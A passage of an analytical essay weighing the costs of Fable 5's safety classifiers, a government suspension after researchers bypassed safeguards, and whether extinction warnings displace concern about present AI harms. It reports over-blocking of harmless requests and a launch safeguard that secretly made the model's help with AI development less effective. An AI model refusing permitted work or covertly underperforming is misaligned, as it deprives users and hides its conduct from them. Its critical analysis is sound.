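| SWE-bench Pro, June 2026 | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June 2026 | 88.0% | 84.3% |
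| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September 2026 | 60.9% | 55.8% |

In the second row, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9 percent of the trials. If those trials account for the whole difference, their success rate fell by about 18 percentage points. Some of the difference could be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced an updated model.

The safeguards also took staff away from other work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company moved people from various teams to double the number working on the safeguards. It doesn't say what those people had been doing, so the effect on their earlier work is unknown.

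### Whether the wide safeguards were worth it

The response threshold for blocking a request can be extremely low. If switching to Opus 4.8 does a user 1 unit of harm and a dangerous answer would do 1 million, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above one in a million. But blocking prevents only the harm that Fable 5 would add beyond what the user could do with information from elsewhere. Refusing to explain natural selection prevents almost no harm, because school biology textbooks explain it.

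Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably safe because, it argues, people who want to do harm disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It calls this a "safety margin". A user who finds a small gap in the classifiers will then usually reach only harmless material. The margin is useful against an opponent who adapts, even though most of the requests it blocks would have done no harm.

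The alternative was to wait for more precise biology safeguards, which Anthropic estimates would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. If the delay had been eight weeks, users would have lost at most a twentieth as much from having 5 percent of sessions blocked over that period as from having no access, even if they got nothing from the blocked sessions. That comparison favours the early release, but it leaves out any misuse that the safeguards failed to stop, and biologists lost far more than other users.

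In a later response to an uncertain warning, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, which would mean the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others can check it.

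The suspension lasted 19 days. The model was available for about 40 days between its launch and the biology update of 7 August. If the safeguards triggered in 5 percent of sessions throughout, they displaced at most the equivalent of two days' use, about a tenth as much as the suspension. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic added a classifier in July that flagged more harmless coding requests.

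Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. The August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests, and in September Anthropic said users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the second reduction came from a decision to let the model look for software flaws, rather than from better detection. Anthropic didn't report in either announcement how the share of dangerous requests missed had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classifiers and how much from accepting a looser setting.

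Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, without telling users, made its help with developing advanced AI models less effective. This secrecy made the safeguard harder to evaluate because, as with ShotSpotter, people don't report false alarms they don't recognise. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise to make the safeguard visible.

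### Whether fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

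The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that reading about one danger makes people worry less about another.

The experiments don't show that money or staff are unaffected. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a researcher can't spend the same hour on both. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, whereas the critics are mainly concerned with years of news coverage and political debate. A legislature might have time for only one AI bill in a session even if its members cared about both problems.

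A rise in spending on extinction risk doesn't prove that money was diverted from work on other AI harms, such as discrimination. If the money comes from a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, the opportunity cost is the nets. Work on discrimination loses funding only if the money would otherwise have gone there, as when a foundation takes it from its discrimination programme. Researchers could test for this with difference-in-differences, comparing changes in discrimination funding at funders that moved towards extinction risk with changes at similar funders that didn't. They would also need to track staff, because a programme can keep its budget and still lose its best people.

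### Where the comparison with patrols fails

A sergeant who sends officers to the wrong alarms can learn from the results and do better next month, but a funder who underestimates an extinction risk may never get a second chance. Being right on average is also less reassuring for a threat that can happen only once than for thousands of burglar alarms, where the results will be close to the average. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, that is very weak evidence about whether the safeguards were necessary, since even a threat with a 5 percent probability fails to happen 19 times in 20.

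AI safety specialists can't switch between threats as quickly as police officers can move from a burglary to a traffic accident. A specialist in discrimination law can't start designing virus-screening software next week, and may leave the field if told to switch. The value of an extra hour of work therefore differs from one specialist to another, and a plan that moves 98 percent of the effort to one threat may be impossible to carry out. The total effort can also grow, because warnings about one threat can attract people and money that would never have gone to the other.

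AI safeguards can lead to the release of more dangerous models, whereas sending a patrol to a burglary doesn't normally create more burglars. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it judged the safeguards strong enough. Comparing Fable 5 with and without safeguards therefore isn't enough to measure their benefit. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model private, the safeguards made its useful abilities widely available and also created whatever risk remained.

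Finally, the sergeant's list puts a value on each hour of police work, and people in the same city can argue about those values. But dividing effort between present discrimination and future extinction means weighing harm to people alive now against the loss of people who might never be born. Better estimates of probability can't settle how much each should count. Two funders who agree on every other number in the example could still choose very different splits because they disagree about whether B's harm is 1,000 times A's.
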